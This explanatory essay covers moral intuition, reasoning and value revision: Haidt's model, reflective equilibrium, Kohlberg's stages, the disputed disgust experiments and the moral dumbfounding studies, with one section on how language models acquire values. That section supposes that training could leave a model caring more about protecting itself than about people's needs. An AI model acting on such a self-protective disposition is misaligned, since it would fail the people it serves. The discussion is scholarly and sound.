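# Moral Intuition, Moral Reasoning and the Revision of Values, in People and in AI

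## Revising values by reflection: the question and the basic ideas

People sometimes change their answer to a moral question after thinking about it. Moral psychologists disagree about how much the thinking contributes to the change. Some hold that conscious reasoning mostly supplies reasons for verdicts that feeling has already settled, while others hold that reasoning regularly produces and corrects moral verdicts. The dispute is old. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Jonathan Haidt (2001) recounts how David Hume derived moral judgments from sentiment in the eighteenth century and how Immanuel Kant tried to refute him. The dispute now matters in practice too, because companies train AI systems to have values, and at least one company hopes its systems will examine those values and endorse them.

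It can be hard to tell which account fits even when the facts of a case are well known. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a congregation in Topeka, Kansas, that pickets funerals with signs saying that God hates gay people. According to The New Yorker's *Conversion via Twitter* (2015), she began arguing on Twitter in September 2009 with David Abitbol, a web developer in Jerusalem who had founded a blog on Jewish culture. One of the church's signs called for the execution of gay people, on the authority of Leviticus. Abitbol knew that Phelps-Roper's mother had a child before marrying, and that Leviticus prescribes death for that too. The church's stock answer was that her mother had repented and gay people had not. Abitbol replied that executing people gives them no chance to repent. Phelps-Roper took the objection to her mother, who cited Romans and treated the matter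 as closed. Phelps-Roper decided that the church was wrong about this and quietly stopped carrying the sign, though she still believed in many of the others.

On one reading, the argument caused this change. It exposed a contradiction in a doctrine she took seriously, and she changed her view only as far as the contradiction required. On the other reading, her feelings had changed first. In December 2009 she felt a pang at the death of the actress Brittany Murphy while church members around her celebrated it, though as a schoolgirl she had greeted the news of the September 11 attacks with "Awesome!" She had made friends among the people she preached at, and Abitbol had set out to be so nice that church members would have trouble hating him. By the time he raised his objection, she may already have wanted to put the sign down and needed only a reason that a believer could accept.

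Phelps-Roper's mother heard the same argument and did not change her mind, so perhaps it only works on a listener whose sympathies have already shifted. In February 2010, Abitbol had asked Phelps-Roper why the church never mentioned another prohibition in Leviticus, on sex with a menstruating woman. She found the point interesting but changed nothing, perhaps because her feelings had not yet shifted enough. But that argument was also weaker, since it accused the church of preaching selectively and did not challenge its doctrine.

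### Intuition, reasoning and rationalization

A moral intuition is a moral verdict that comes to mind without awareness of the steps that produced it. In Haidt's definition, the verdict also carries a feeling of good or bad, like or dislike. He still considers intuition a kind of cognition, so in distinguishing it from reasoning he is not contrasting emotion with thought. Moral reasoning is conscious, step-by-step thinking that weighs considerations to reach or check a moral verdict. On Haidt's definition, at least a few of the steps must be conscious, though others may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) also allows for tacit reasoning, which resembles the explicit kind but involves no deliberate attempt to reach a well-supported answer. Some defenders of reason rely on this broader definition.

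Rationalization means supporting a verdict with reasons that did not cause it. A person can rationalize a correct verdict with a sound argument, and nobody can detect this by inspecting the argument, because the fault is in how the person reached the verdict.

Value revision is a lasting change in what an agent judges good or right, as opposed to a change in its factual beliefs. Someone who drops an objection to a medicine after learning that it is safe has probably revised no values. The two kinds of change are harder to tell apart in practice. Haidt discusses a 1991 study by Elliot Turiel and colleagues, who found that people who think life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, while people who think it begins later generally do not. Turiel's group concluded that different factual beliefs lead to different moral judgments. Haidt answered that the correlation fits the opposite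 order equally well, with a gut feeling against abortion coming first and the belief about conception following to support it. A survey of opinions cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers have to change either the belief or the feeling and test whether the other changes too.

### Switch and Footbridge

Much of that experimental work uses two cases. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which kills him. Acting would save five people and kill one in both cases, but the cases differ in two ways. The man's death in Footbridge is the means of saving the five, whereas the death in Switch is a foreseen side effect. Footbridge also requires the bystander to use physical force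 on the man. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, describes an experiment that modified the cases to separate these two features. People judged the harmful act least acceptable when both were present.

Accepting the harm because it saves more people is called the utilitarian response, and rejecting it as wrong is called the deontological response. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* interprets the first as reflecting concern for the greater good and the second as reflecting a principle of not harming others. But the labels describe only people's answers, and someone who would push the man out of indifference to him gives the same "yes" as a convinced utilitarian.

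*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch and 51% in Footbridge, and Switch had more support in every country. The visitors chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the ordering is more reliable than the percentages. The paper also cites data in which acceptance of Footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to roughly 45 to 60% among people born after 1990.

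### Reflective equilibrium

Someone who says yes to Switch and no to Footbridge has reason to reflect, since no simple rule about saving lives gives both answers. The philosopher John Rawls described how such reflection should work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out the method. A person begins with considered judgments, those made while well informed, calm and without a personal stake. She then looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment clash, she revises one or the other. She has reached reflective equilibrium when the principles and the judgments about cases fit together.

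The principle that one should always save the greater number fits the reasoner's verdict on Switch but conflicts with her verdict on Footbridge. She can keep the principle and give up her verdict on Footbridge, or she can amend the principle so that it forbids using anyone's death as a means. She then has to test the amended principle against further cases. In Loop, a third case that Awad and colleagues tested, the side track curves back to the main line, and the trolley would still reach the five if the one worker's body did not stop it. His death looks like a means of saving them, although many people find this hard to decide. An average of 72% still endorsed the sacrifice. If she shares that verdict, she must again revise either the principle or the verdict.

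Rawls distinguished a narrow version of the method, which only smooths out irregularities in the initial judgments, from a wide one, in which the reasoner considers every plausible principle and the arguments for and against each. In the wide version, even firm convictions are only "provisional fixed points", and a person's sense of justice may change radically. Philosophers disagree about how much initial commitments should constrain revision. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favor, while Michael DePaul allows for something like a conversion. Rawls also let people discard judgments they hold without confidence. The encyclopedia describes a troubling case in which a person with far-right commitments is only weakly drawn toward equality, and so would discard the one judgment that might have corrected the rest. Rawls did not assume that there is only one equilibrium.

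All this is a proposal about how to justify moral views. It leaves open whether people can follow it, or whether they just keep whichever view feels stronger each time two conflict.

### Kohlberg's stages and three later accounts

For much of the twentieth century, the leading psychological answer was that people can revise their values by reflection, and that they get better at it as they grow up. Lawrence Kohlberg interviewed 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16, about moral dilemmas. In the best known, Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife. The druggist who discovered it charges ten times what it costs him to make and refuses to lower the price, so Heinz breaks in and steals it. Kohlberg was interested mainly in the boys' reasons for approving or disapproving of the theft, and he sorted those reasons into six stages. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain,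 1985) illustrates the stages with answers about Heinz.

| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Authorities permit it | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| 2. Individualism and exchange | It serves one's interests or is a fair deal | He might steal if he wants his wife to live, but need not if he would rather remarry |
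| 3. Good interpersonal relationships | It comes from good motives | He was a good man for wanting to save her |
| 4. Maintaining the social order | It keeps society working | His motives were good, but there would be chaos if everyone broke the law |
| 5. Social contract and individual rights | It respects basic rights and fair procedures | Her right to live outweighs property, though the judge should still punish him lightly |
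| 6. Universal principles | Everyone affected could accept it from any position | Even the druggist, imagining himself as the wife, would put life first |

Kohlberg studied people's reasons rather than their verdicts, because a child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both condemn the theft. He thought people move to higher stages by arguing. Crain imagines a man who says that everyone must obey the law because society depends on it. A woman points out that Nazi Germany was well organized, and the man notices the conflict and starts to rethink his position. Kohlberg stopped scoring stage 6, the highest, partly because researchers had not found people who consistently reasoned at that stage and partly because his interviews could not distinguish it from stage 5. A deeper problem is that the reasons people gave an interviewer may not be what produced their verdicts.

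Three accounts of moral judgment now compete. Haidt's social intuitionist model holds that intuition causes moral judgment and that reasoning mainly serves to persuade others. The dual-process theory of the psychologist Joshua Greene holds that two kinds of process produce competing moral responses, and that deliberation can override some intuitions. Rationalist accounts hold that reasoning regularly causes and corrects moral judgments. Kohlberg meant conscious reasoning in words, but other rationalist accounts allow for unconscious reasoning.

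The opposing views are closer than their slogans suggest. Haidt grants that some people, especially philosophers, change their minds by private thought, and claims only that this is rare. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often this happens and under what conditions, which a single story like Phelps-Roper's cannot settle.

### How a language model comes by its values

A language model acquires its dispositions in two main phases. In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, and the network learns how people talk about morality. The developer then trains it further on feedback. Human raters compare its answers, or another AI model compares them against written principles, and training makes the preferred sort of answer more likely. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar,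 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses a document it calls a constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Fortune (2026) reported that the current version moves away from a list of simple principles and is meant to teach the model why it should act in certain ways. Before answering, many models also write out their reasoning in a chain of thought. As with the picket sign, the question is whether that text produces the answer or merely accompanies it.

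Interest in what such a system would value after reflection comes partly from its makers. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) borrow Rawls's term and hope that Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium in which it endorses its core values. If it comes to disagree after genuine reflection, they want to know. They argue that values merely imposed on an agent are brittle, and that the agent may rationalize them away. They concede that their training is imprecise and that training a narrow behavior can have broad effects. A model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might come to care more in general about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs. Reflection would then start from values that nobody intended, and it might correct them or entrench them. Askell and colleagues do not rely entirely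 on reflection, and they want Claude to keep accepting human oversight even if it rejects their reasons for it.

### Five questions

Five things that researchers can measure would help to tell the accounts apart.

1. How far do verdicts move? An experimenter can ask for a verdict on a scale, have people reflect, and ask again. If reasoning mostly defends what intuition has delivered, private reflection should shift verdicts little, and least of all where the intuition is strong. A comparison group that reads a poor argument, or none, helps to separate the effect of good reasons from that of a second look.

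2. In which direction do they move? Kohlberg expected people to progress toward more general principles. Haidt's model gives more weight to company: people should drift toward the judgments of their friends and allies, whatever those happen to be. In the trolley cases, the corresponding measure is whether reflection adds utilitarian responses or deontological ones.

3. Does the endpoint depend on the path? An order effect is a change in judgment caused only by the sequence in which cases are presented, and the encyclopedia's article on moral reasoning notes that even professional philosophers are prone to it. Suppose two people start with the same judgments, consider the same cases in a different order and settle on different principles. Then there may be no single answer to what either of them "would value on reflection".

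4. Does learning a value's origin weaken it? A debunking argument says that a belief loses support because what caused it does not track the truth. Phelps-Roper had learned her values from her grandfather's pulpit, and most people could tell a similar story about some of theirs. If reasoning governs judgment, a convincing story of this kind should loosen the value. If the intuition comes back at full strength, reasoning has less of a grip. The test is an obvious one for language models, since developers publish accounts of how they trained them.

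5. Does a changed principle change conduct? Here the early evidence looks mixed. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion*, found that professional ethicists behave no better, on average, than other professors. Yet Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, had 730 students read a short argument for vegetarianism and discuss it for fifty minutes, and found an effect on what students ate. The results need not conflict, because one concerns a career of reflection and conduct in general, and the other a single argument aimed at a single habit.

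## The social intuitionist model: verdict first, reasons after

In his 2001 article, Haidt drew moral judgment as a diagram of two people joined by arrows, which he called links. Each link is a process that can produce, defend or change a moral judgment. He thinks people rely mostly on four of them in everyday life: intuitive judgment, post hoc reasoning, reasoned persuasion and social persuasion. The other two, reasoned judgment and private reflection, are rare ways for a person to change her mind alone.

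### One quarrel, six links

Haidt illustrates part of the model with a friend who complains that a man named Robert has mistreated her. A longer version of the story can illustrate every link in the model. Suppose Robert promised to help Anna move house and never turned up, and Anna is now telling Ben about it.

Anna's verdict was an intuitive judgment: as she stood among her boxes, she felt a flash of disapproval and could report no steps leading to it. She then looked for support, recalling that Robert had let her down before and that people ought to keep their promises. This post hoc reasoning took real effort, but she began it after reaching her verdict and looked only for reasons in its favor.

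When Anna puts her case to Ben, she is attempting reasoned persuasion. Haidt thinks such arguments succeed, when they do, by triggering a new intuition in the listener, and that their logic matters much less. If Anna describes sitting on the curb in the rain until dark, Ben may feel sorry for her and see Robert differently. Social persuasion needs no argument. Because Ben likes Anna, simply knowing that she condemns Robert pulls Ben's judgment toward hers. Haidt grants that this sometimes produces only outward conformity, but he thinks people's private judgments often change too.

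If Robert were a stranger to Ben, the matter would probably end there. But if Robert is Ben's friend, Ben has a reason to think harder. He might recall that he has blamed other people for breaking such promises, see that friendship is no excuse, and conclude against his own inclination that Robert did wrong. Haidt expects this kind of reasoned judgment mainly where the initial intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. Where the intuition is strong, he expects a "dual attitude", in which Ben says that Robert was wrong but still feels that he was not.

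Ben might instead use private reflection, picturing the day from Anna's side and then from Robert's, and have a different intuition each time. He can then go with the stronger intuition or use a principle to choose between them. Haidt says people usually consider a problem this way until one side feels right, and then stop.

Ben then answers Anna, and the cycle of intuition, reasons and persuasion starts again in her. Haidt expects two friends to converge if at least one began without a strong view. If both began with strong and opposite intuitions, he expects arguing to achieve little, and it may even drive them apart, because each objection prompts the other to build a better defense.

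### Why Haidt doubts that reasoning causes judgment

By 2001, psychologists had shown that people quickly evaluate nearly everything they perceive. If an experimenter flashes a pleasant or unpleasant word just before an object, the word changes how long people take to evaluate the object, so the feeling the word evokes must arise within about a quarter of a second. People who watch a stranger for as little as five seconds form almost the same impression as they would at leisure. People also assume that attractive strangers are kind. Haidt calls this the dual-process problem, because a quick process runs alongside reasoning and Kohlberg's followers had studied only the reasoning. He suspects that their interviews also exaggerated the role of reasoning, since a psychologist who challenges every answer forces people to argue. This criticism of the method is fair. But forming a first impression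 of a stranger is very different from judging the Heinz dilemma, and the existence of a quick process does not show that it prevails when it conflicts with reasoning.

Haidt compares reasoning to a lawyer defending a client, and calls this the motivated-reasoning problem. Lord, Ross and Lepper had shown in 1979 that students with strong views on the death penalty accepted research supporting their side uncritically and found fault with research opposing it. In another experiment, people who expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose opinion they knew shifted their own opinion toward the partner's beforehand. People also tend to stop looking for evidence once they find one piece that makes sense to them. Haidt concedes that reasoning can be objective when people have time, want to be accurate, and have no prior verdict to defend and nobody to please. He thinks hypothetical dilemmas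 in a laboratory may meet these conditions, but gossip and quarrels do not.

That concession makes the model harder to refute, because Haidt can dismiss good reasoning in a laboratory as unrepresentative, but he did propose tests. If he is right, distracting people while they judge should make their justifications worse without changing their verdicts. People should also begin to change the facts of the story to suit their verdict as an interview becomes more like ordinary conversation.

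The post hoc problem starts from an experiment on electric shocks. Nisbett and Schachter (1966) gave some participants a dummy pill and told them it caused palpitations and similar symptoms that the shocks would also produce. These people put up with four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for what they felt. Only a quarter said they had made this connection. The rest offered other explanations, and one suggested that building radios as a boy had accustomed him to shocks. Haidt thinks people explain their moral verdicts in the same way, by choosing a plausible reason from the stock their culture supplies.

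His best evidence for this concerns children. A child who says that hitting is wrong "because you get punished" is at Kohlberg's first stage. But Turiel found that young children also call hitting wrong when nobody punishes it, so they cannot be applying a rule about punishment. In this moral case, the stated reason does not explain the verdict. The child may still have a reason but be bad at stating it. Turiel, a rationalist, believes that children are responding to the harm.

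The action problem is about how moral reasoning relates to conduct. A 1980 review by Augusto Blasi found that people who score higher on moral reasoning behave somewhat better, but intelligence is correlated with both. Two later studies compared people known for exceptional service to others with ordinary people and found no difference in their reasoning on Kohlberg's measures. Psychopaths are often intelligent and know which acts are wrong and whom they hurt, but they do not care. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the bridge of the nose. They could still solve hypothetical moral dilemmas, but they had lost most of their emotional responses and made disastrous decisions in their own lives.

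This seems to be the weakest of the four grounds, at least as an argument about judgment. The psychopaths and Damasio's patients could still tell what morality required, so a rationalist can say that reasoning produces the verdict and feeling motivates people to act on it.

### The disgust experiments

In two more direct tests that Haidt cites, researchers tried to change people's feelings and see whether their moral verdicts changed too. Batson, Engel and Fridell (1999) played people stories in which freedom or equality was under threat, and gave them false readings of their bodily reactions. When asked later which value should be the theme of a week of university events, people tended to choose the one they thought had stirred them more. Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized volunteers to feel a pang of disgust at the word "take" or "often", then had them judge six stories about mildly disgusting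 acts. The volunteers condemned the acts more harshly when the story contained their word.

Disgust became the favorite emotion for such work because an experimenter can produce it without mentioning anything immoral. In *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment*, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues induced disgust in four experiments, using a bad smell, a filthy room, a disgusting memory and a disgusting film clip. Disgust made moral judgments harsher in all four, but in three of them only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

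The effect has not held up well. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants. On average, disgust raised the severity of moral judgments by 0.11 standard deviations, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation. The average was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published results for negative findings that had probably gone unpublished, the estimate fell to -0.01.

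They regard even 0.11 as an upper limit, because some of the experiments may have provoked moral disapproval as well as disgust before participants began judging. The film clip used in several of them shows a drug addict searching a filthy toilet, and viewers may disapprove of him as well as feel sick. A participant who has to work at a greasy desk may disapprove of the experimenter. The pooled studies also include one closely resembling the hypnosis experiment, in which David and Olatunji (2011) conditioned people to feel disgust at the word "part" and found no effect on their verdicts.

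In Landy and Goodwin's analysis, tastes and smells had stronger effects on moral judgment than pictures or memories did. The most impressive result came from Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011), who gave 57 people a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water. Those who drank the tonic judged wrongdoing more harshly by more than a standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in eleven studies with 1,137 people, reported in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. The effects were much smaller than in the original, some were in the opposite direction, and no pooled estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. One analysis did find that people judged more harshly after the tonic than after water, but it found no such difference between the tonic and the punch.

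The original researchers have contested some of this. Schnall and two colleagues had reported that people judged less harshly if they washed their hands after a disgusting clip, but a much larger replication by Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan found no difference. Schnall replied that the new participants' ratings were so near the top of the scale that no effect could have shown. Yarkoni (2014) rejected that explanation in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*. Schnall, Haidt and colleagues also replied to the meta-analysis, maintaining that it had confirmed most of their findings and that Landy and Goodwin had drawn the wrong conclusions. Landy and Goodwin defended those conclusions in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*.

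Easily disgusted people tend to be stricter moral judges. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) estimated the correlation at 0.23 across more than 72,000 people. But this correlation involves a lasting trait rather than a passing feeling of disgust, and strict people may notice more that disgusts them. Landy and Piazza found that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and that being easily disgusted also predicts judgments of competence and art.

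This evidence counts against the idea that unrelated feelings readily influence moral verdicts. It is weaker evidence against the model itself, because an intuition in Haidt's sense is a response to the act being judged, unlike nausea from a drink. Still, the model has lost what looked like its best experimental support, and the remaining evidence is mostly correlational and mixed. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead dog. How much the act would bother participants predicted their verdicts better than whether they thought it was harmful. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) used stories in which disgust and harm conflicted, because only incest could prevent a serious harm. Landy and Goodwin report that in this study, people's beliefs about which course would do the least harm were the better predictor of their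 verdicts.

### Changing values through other people

If Haidt is right, most value revision starts with other people. A friend's disapproval can prompt it, and so can a description that makes the listener see the matter in a new way. Haidt cites Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which he thinks worked mainly through metaphors and images that made white Americans feel the injustice of segregation. Abitbol's long campaign of friendliness toward Phelps-Roper would fit this pattern. Refuting an opponent's arguments should usually fail to change their verdict, because the verdict did not depend on those arguments. Haidt thinks people rarely notice this. They believe that their own views rest on reasons and expect a good rebuttal to move the other side, and when it does not, they conclude that the other side is insincere.

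Haidt also doubts that adults acquire values by learning principles. He cites Yasuko Minoura's study of Japanese children whose fathers' jobs took the family to California for a few years. Those who lived there between the ages of about 9 and 15 came to feel as Americans do about problems between friends. Those who arrived later could state the American norms but never came to feel that they were self-evident. An adult who reads a convincing book of ethics might likewise recite the new principle but keep the old intuitions. Haidt therefore puts more hope in practice and the influence of other people. He admires the experimental schools that Kohlberg set up in the 1970s, where students and teachers made the rules together with one vote each. He thinks years of this would train students' intuitions about fairness better than lessons in reasoning. He advises a person who wants to judge better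 to talk to wise and open-minded people, who will trigger intuitions she would not have had alone.

All this depends on Haidt's hypothesis that people rarely revise their moral views on their own. He infers it from research on biased reasoning in general, and he had no count of how often such revision happens.

### Earlier reasoning behind present intuitions

In *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, Pizarro and Bloom (2003) accept that intuitions are fast and automatic but argue that people can influence which ones they have. One way is to think about a situation differently. A teacher who is angry at a student for missing an exam becomes sympathetic after learning of a death in the student's family. In studies using films of factory accidents, people told to watch in a detached, analytical way showed less bodily distress. People can also choose what they are exposed to. Students who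 chose a course on racism with an African American professor ended it with weaker automatic bias against African Americans. People also use this control to avoid caring. Participants who knew they would later be asked to help someone preferred to watch an unemotional film about that person. After the Second World War, Belgians wanted to try collaborators quickly because they knew from the previous war that sentences would become milder as passions cooled.

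None of this contradicts the diagram, as Pizarro and Bloom admit, and imagining another person's position is close to what Haidt calls private reflection. They also accept that deliberate reasoning may be a small part of moral life, but they argue that its frequency is a poor guide to its importance. Someone who has once thought through the ethics of stem cell research may answer every later question about it instantly. A psychologist who sampled those answers would find only intuition, even though the person had originally reached their view by reasoning.

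They add that people outside laboratories do struggle with moral questions, and that some end up disagreeing with everyone around them. Some children in meat-eating families insist on becoming vegetarians, and some non-Jews in Nazi Germany risked their own safety to help Jews. These cases are awkward for a model in which other people have so much influence on moral judgment. Haidt can reply that the dissenters felt conflicting intuitions or found other allies. That may be true, but the model would then fit conformity and dissent equally well.

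Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, supports a similar argument with experimental evidence. Much of it concerns stereotypes, which Haidt had used as an example of automatic judgment. In one experiment, researchers brought positive or negative character traits to participants' minds, then asked them to form an impression of somebody. The traits influenced most participants' impressions. Those whom the researchers had motivated to be accurate resisted the influence, but only if they did not have to rehearse a string of digits while forming their impression. Because rehearsing digits uses up attention, which automatic processes do not need, Fine concludes that a controlled process had intervened between the intuition and the judgment.

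Fine also thinks that such control can become automatic. Monteith and Voils (1998) studied people with little prejudice, some of whom admitted that they still reacted to certain groups in ways they disapproved of. Those who admitted this rated racist jokes more favorably when distracted. Those who reported no such reactions disliked the jokes whether distracted or not. Fine suggests that they had once controlled their reactions deliberately and no longer needed to. But they may equally have grown up without the prejudice, which a comparison between two groups cannot rule out. An experiment by Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues is better evidence, because the participants formed an intention not to stereotype, for instance, old or homeless people, and afterwards did not show the usual automatic activation of the stereotype.

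Fine's findings challenge both of Haidt's claims about reasoned judgment, that it is rare and that it leaves the old intuition in place. She treats its frequency as an open question, but notes that over 90% of people report reacting to stereotyped groups in ways they think they should not. This is hard to reconcile with Haidt's picture of reasoning as a lawyer who defends whatever intuition delivers. Some of her evidence also fits Haidt's view, however. In one experiment, people held back the stereotype of African Americans but freely applied the stereotype of skinheads, because they thought only the first was unacceptable. They may well have picked up that norm from the people around them. Fine and Haidt also both rely on priming experiments much like the disgust studies, so anyone who distrusts those studies has reason to be wary of the evidence for both views.

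### Does the model leave reasoning out?

Herbert Saltzstein and Tziporah Kasachkoff objected in 2004 that the model gives reasoning no role, reduces social influence to compliance and ignores development. Haidt denied all three charges in *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum*, saying they fit only a stripped-down "possum" version of his model. The 2001 article, read literally, supports him. Four of the model's six links involve reasoning, three of those can change a judgment, and a good part of the article is about how children's intuitions develop.

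But Haidt left two matters open to fair dispute, including the scope and nature of moral reasoning, and the objection still has some force there. In his account of reasoned persuasion, an argument works by setting off a feeling, so a bad argument with a vivid image should persuade as well as a good one. If listeners can tell the two apart, as the rationalists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber later argued, then reasons matter more to persuasion than he allows. In *SIM and the city*, Clarke considers Haidt's case against rationalism plausible but thinks a decisive one needs more experiments. Kasachkoff also argues that the model's best-known support, interviews in which people condemn harmless incest between a brother and sister but cannot say why, does not justify its conclusions about reasoning.

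## Moral dumbfounding: judgments kept without reasons

In the incest story used in those interviews, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, are traveling together in France on vacation from college. One night, in a cabin near the beach, they decide that having sex would be interesting and fun. Julie is already taking birth control pills, and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) presented this story to about 30 students at the University of Virginia, asked whether what the siblings did was OK, and had an experimenter argue with those who said no.

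Most of the students kept condemning the act, and some admitted they could not say why. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". But an interviewer can only observe that people fail to give a reason or admit to having none. A person might have a reason and be unable to state it, and much of the later dispute is about how often that happens.

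### Five tasks and a devil's advocate

According to the study procedure quoted in the lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding*, each student did five tasks. Besides the story of Julie and Mark, there was one about a pathology lab worker who cooks and eats a piece of a donated cadaver. The researchers wrote both stories so that nobody came to harm, because harm is what Western participants usually cite when they condemn something. They used the Heinz dilemma for comparison, expecting it to encourage analytical reasoning. The other two tasks were not about morality. In one, the experimenter dipped a sterilized cockroach into a glass of juice and invited the student to drink. In the other, the student could earn two dollars by signing a paper that sold her soul to the experimenter, with a note at the bottom that the contract was not binding.

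After each answer, the experimenter played devil's advocate. The experimenter told students who brought up inbreeding that the siblings had used two forms of birth control, and told those who brought up emotional damage that the siblings had suffered none. The experimenter also argued that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting. The researchers looked for signs of dumbfounding: dropped arguments, puzzled frowns, bare declarations such as "It's just wrong to do that!", and admissions by students that they could not explain their verdict. Students made more bare declarations about incest than about Heinz. They also admitted more often that they could not explain themselves when the topic was incest, cannibalism or the soul.

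At the start, 20% of the students thought that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did, so the arguments persuaded about four people. The remaining 68% overstates the rate of dumbfounding, because it includes everyone who wasn't persuaded, even those who still believed they had a good reason.

The result became famous, and Haidt used it to support his social intuitionist model. But McHugh (2018) points out in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* that the direct evidence for dumbfounding consisted of this one study, which was never peer reviewed. Haidt and Björklund later mentioned a second study, in which half the participants did a distracting task at the same time. The distraction increased dumbfounding but did not change verdicts, as Haidt's model predicts, but the original report did not include the data. McHugh ran seven experiments meant to raise or lower the rate of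 dumbfounding, four of them using distraction, and found only weak support for the explanations they tested.

### Did the students believe the story?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that participants had reasons all along but were discouraged from mentioning them during the interview. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that the relationship would not suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or the people close to them.

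The team then ran its own version of the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act. These students could pick reasons from a list of five, all about harm, and add others of their own. They could also pick a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. The experimenter went through the precautions in the story and told them to assume that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons they gave fell from 2 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason.

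By the standards of the original study, most of these students were dumbfounded. But all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the experimenter pointed out the conflict to 17 of them, all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. A few could not explain why they had done so. Most of the rest said they had felt pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. Ten students had objected that incest breaks a moral rule, and seven of them later said they had no strong reason, although the experimenter's argument that there was no harm did not address that objection.

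In a third study, the team tried to count the people who really had no reasons. They surveyed 53 students over several weeks, and 36 condemned the act. The team counted a student as having no supporting reason only if the student could believe that the act did no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is acceptable when nobody is harmed. Fourteen students met both conditions, and only four of them had condemned Julie and Mark.

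The researchers interviewed those four and asked them to reconsider their answers. One woman withdrew her verdict. Another kept hers but gave up the principle that harmless violations are acceptable. Both resolved a conflict between a principle and a judgment by revising one of them, as the method of reflective equilibrium prescribes. One man said he had only meant to report what society thinks. The other man admitted that his answers were inconsistent but changed none of them. He was the only one of the 53 whom Royzman and colleagues counted as dumbfounded.

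They noted that one in 53, or 1.9%, is not significantly more than zero. This is weak evidence that dumbfounding hardly exists, because one case in 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The interviews that reduced the count from four to one also put students under pressure to be consistent. The team had blamed pressure from the interviewer for the appearance of dumbfounding, but the same kind of pressure may have helped to remove it here.

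### What counts as a reason

The two camps also disagree about what a reason is. Björklund and colleagues treated "It's just wrong" as a sign that the speaker had no reason. Royzman and colleagues think it may be shorthand for a moral rule: incest is wrong, this was incest, so this was wrong. Six of their interviewees began by simply declaring the act wrong, and all six stated such a rule when the interviewer asked them to elaborate. A critic can reply that the rule only restates the verdict in general terms. But most people would struggle to go much deeper if asked why cruelty is wrong, and it would be odd to conclude that they have no reason to condemn it.

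The original standard looks especially strict in the cockroach task. If a student still refused the juice after hearing that the insect was sterile, the researchers counted the student as dumbfounded. Royzman's team objects that drinking the juice would be unpleasant, which is a good reason to refuse it. They object similarly to the experimenter's claim that disgust does not make an act wrong. Haidt later argued that many people treat purity as a moral value in its own right, and his questionnaire on moral values includes the statement that people should not do disgusting things even if they harm no one. If a student held that view, the experimenter's claim would have ruled out one of her reasons in advance.

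### Endorsing a reason and judging because of it

In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated the original interview and then ran a version of it on a computer. In the last two computer samples, 20% and 16% of participants were dumbfounded. These figures rise to 32% and 24% if declarations given without reasons also count as dumbfounding.

Three years later, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues objected that agreeing with a reason does not show that the reason produced the judgment. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because changing and drying off is too much effort. When his friend then remembers that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, Pat agrees at once that this is a reason to stay away, although he had already decided not to go.

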